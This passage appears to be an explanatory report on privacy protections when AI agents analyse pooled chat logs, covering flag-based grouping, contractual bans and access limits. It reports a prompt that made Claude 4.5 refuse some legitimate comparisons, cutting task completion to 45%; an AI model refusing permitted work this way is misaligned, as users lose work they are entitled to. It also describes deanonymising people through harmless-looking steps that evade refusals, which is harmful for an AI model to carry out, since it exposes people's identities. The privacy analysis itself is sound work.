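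Grouping conversations only after a flag protects privacy less when the links are inaccurate, even though it seems like the strongest restriction. In the earlier example of 20,000 pooled conversations, the test linked each suspicious conversation to about 215 others, mostly from other people. If these links fall at random, 10 flags would expose about 10% of the pool to review, and 100 flags about 66%. The provider would need rare flags or much stricter links to keep most people's conversations out of review. It would also have to keep everyone's requests for a while in case a later flag made them relevant.

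A promise not to name anyone is easy to make but hard for an outsider to check. The EDPB accepts a contractual ban only as a supplement to technical measures, and doesn't treat it as equivalent to a legal ban, because the parties can revise or ignore it. A provider could keep the groups out of reach of the staff and programs that handle named accounts, and let an independent auditor inspect the access records.

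Ko and colleagues' test on masked chat logs showed that removing names from the text is not enough to protect privacy. Denying an analysis agent access to the web and to account records would remove the outside facts it needs to link a profile to a name.

Instructions to the agent can also help. When Ko and colleagues added a privacy-aware system prompt to their benchmark, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 7% of ordinary analysis tasks, down from 77%, and still completed 92% of the tasks, down from 97%. When the request named a person to look for, linking fell from 98% to 3%, but completion fell from 99% to 45%, partly because the model also refused legitimate comparisons. Lermen and colleagues doubt that refusals can stop a determined user, because their method consists of steps that look harmless separately, such as summarising a profile and ranking search results.
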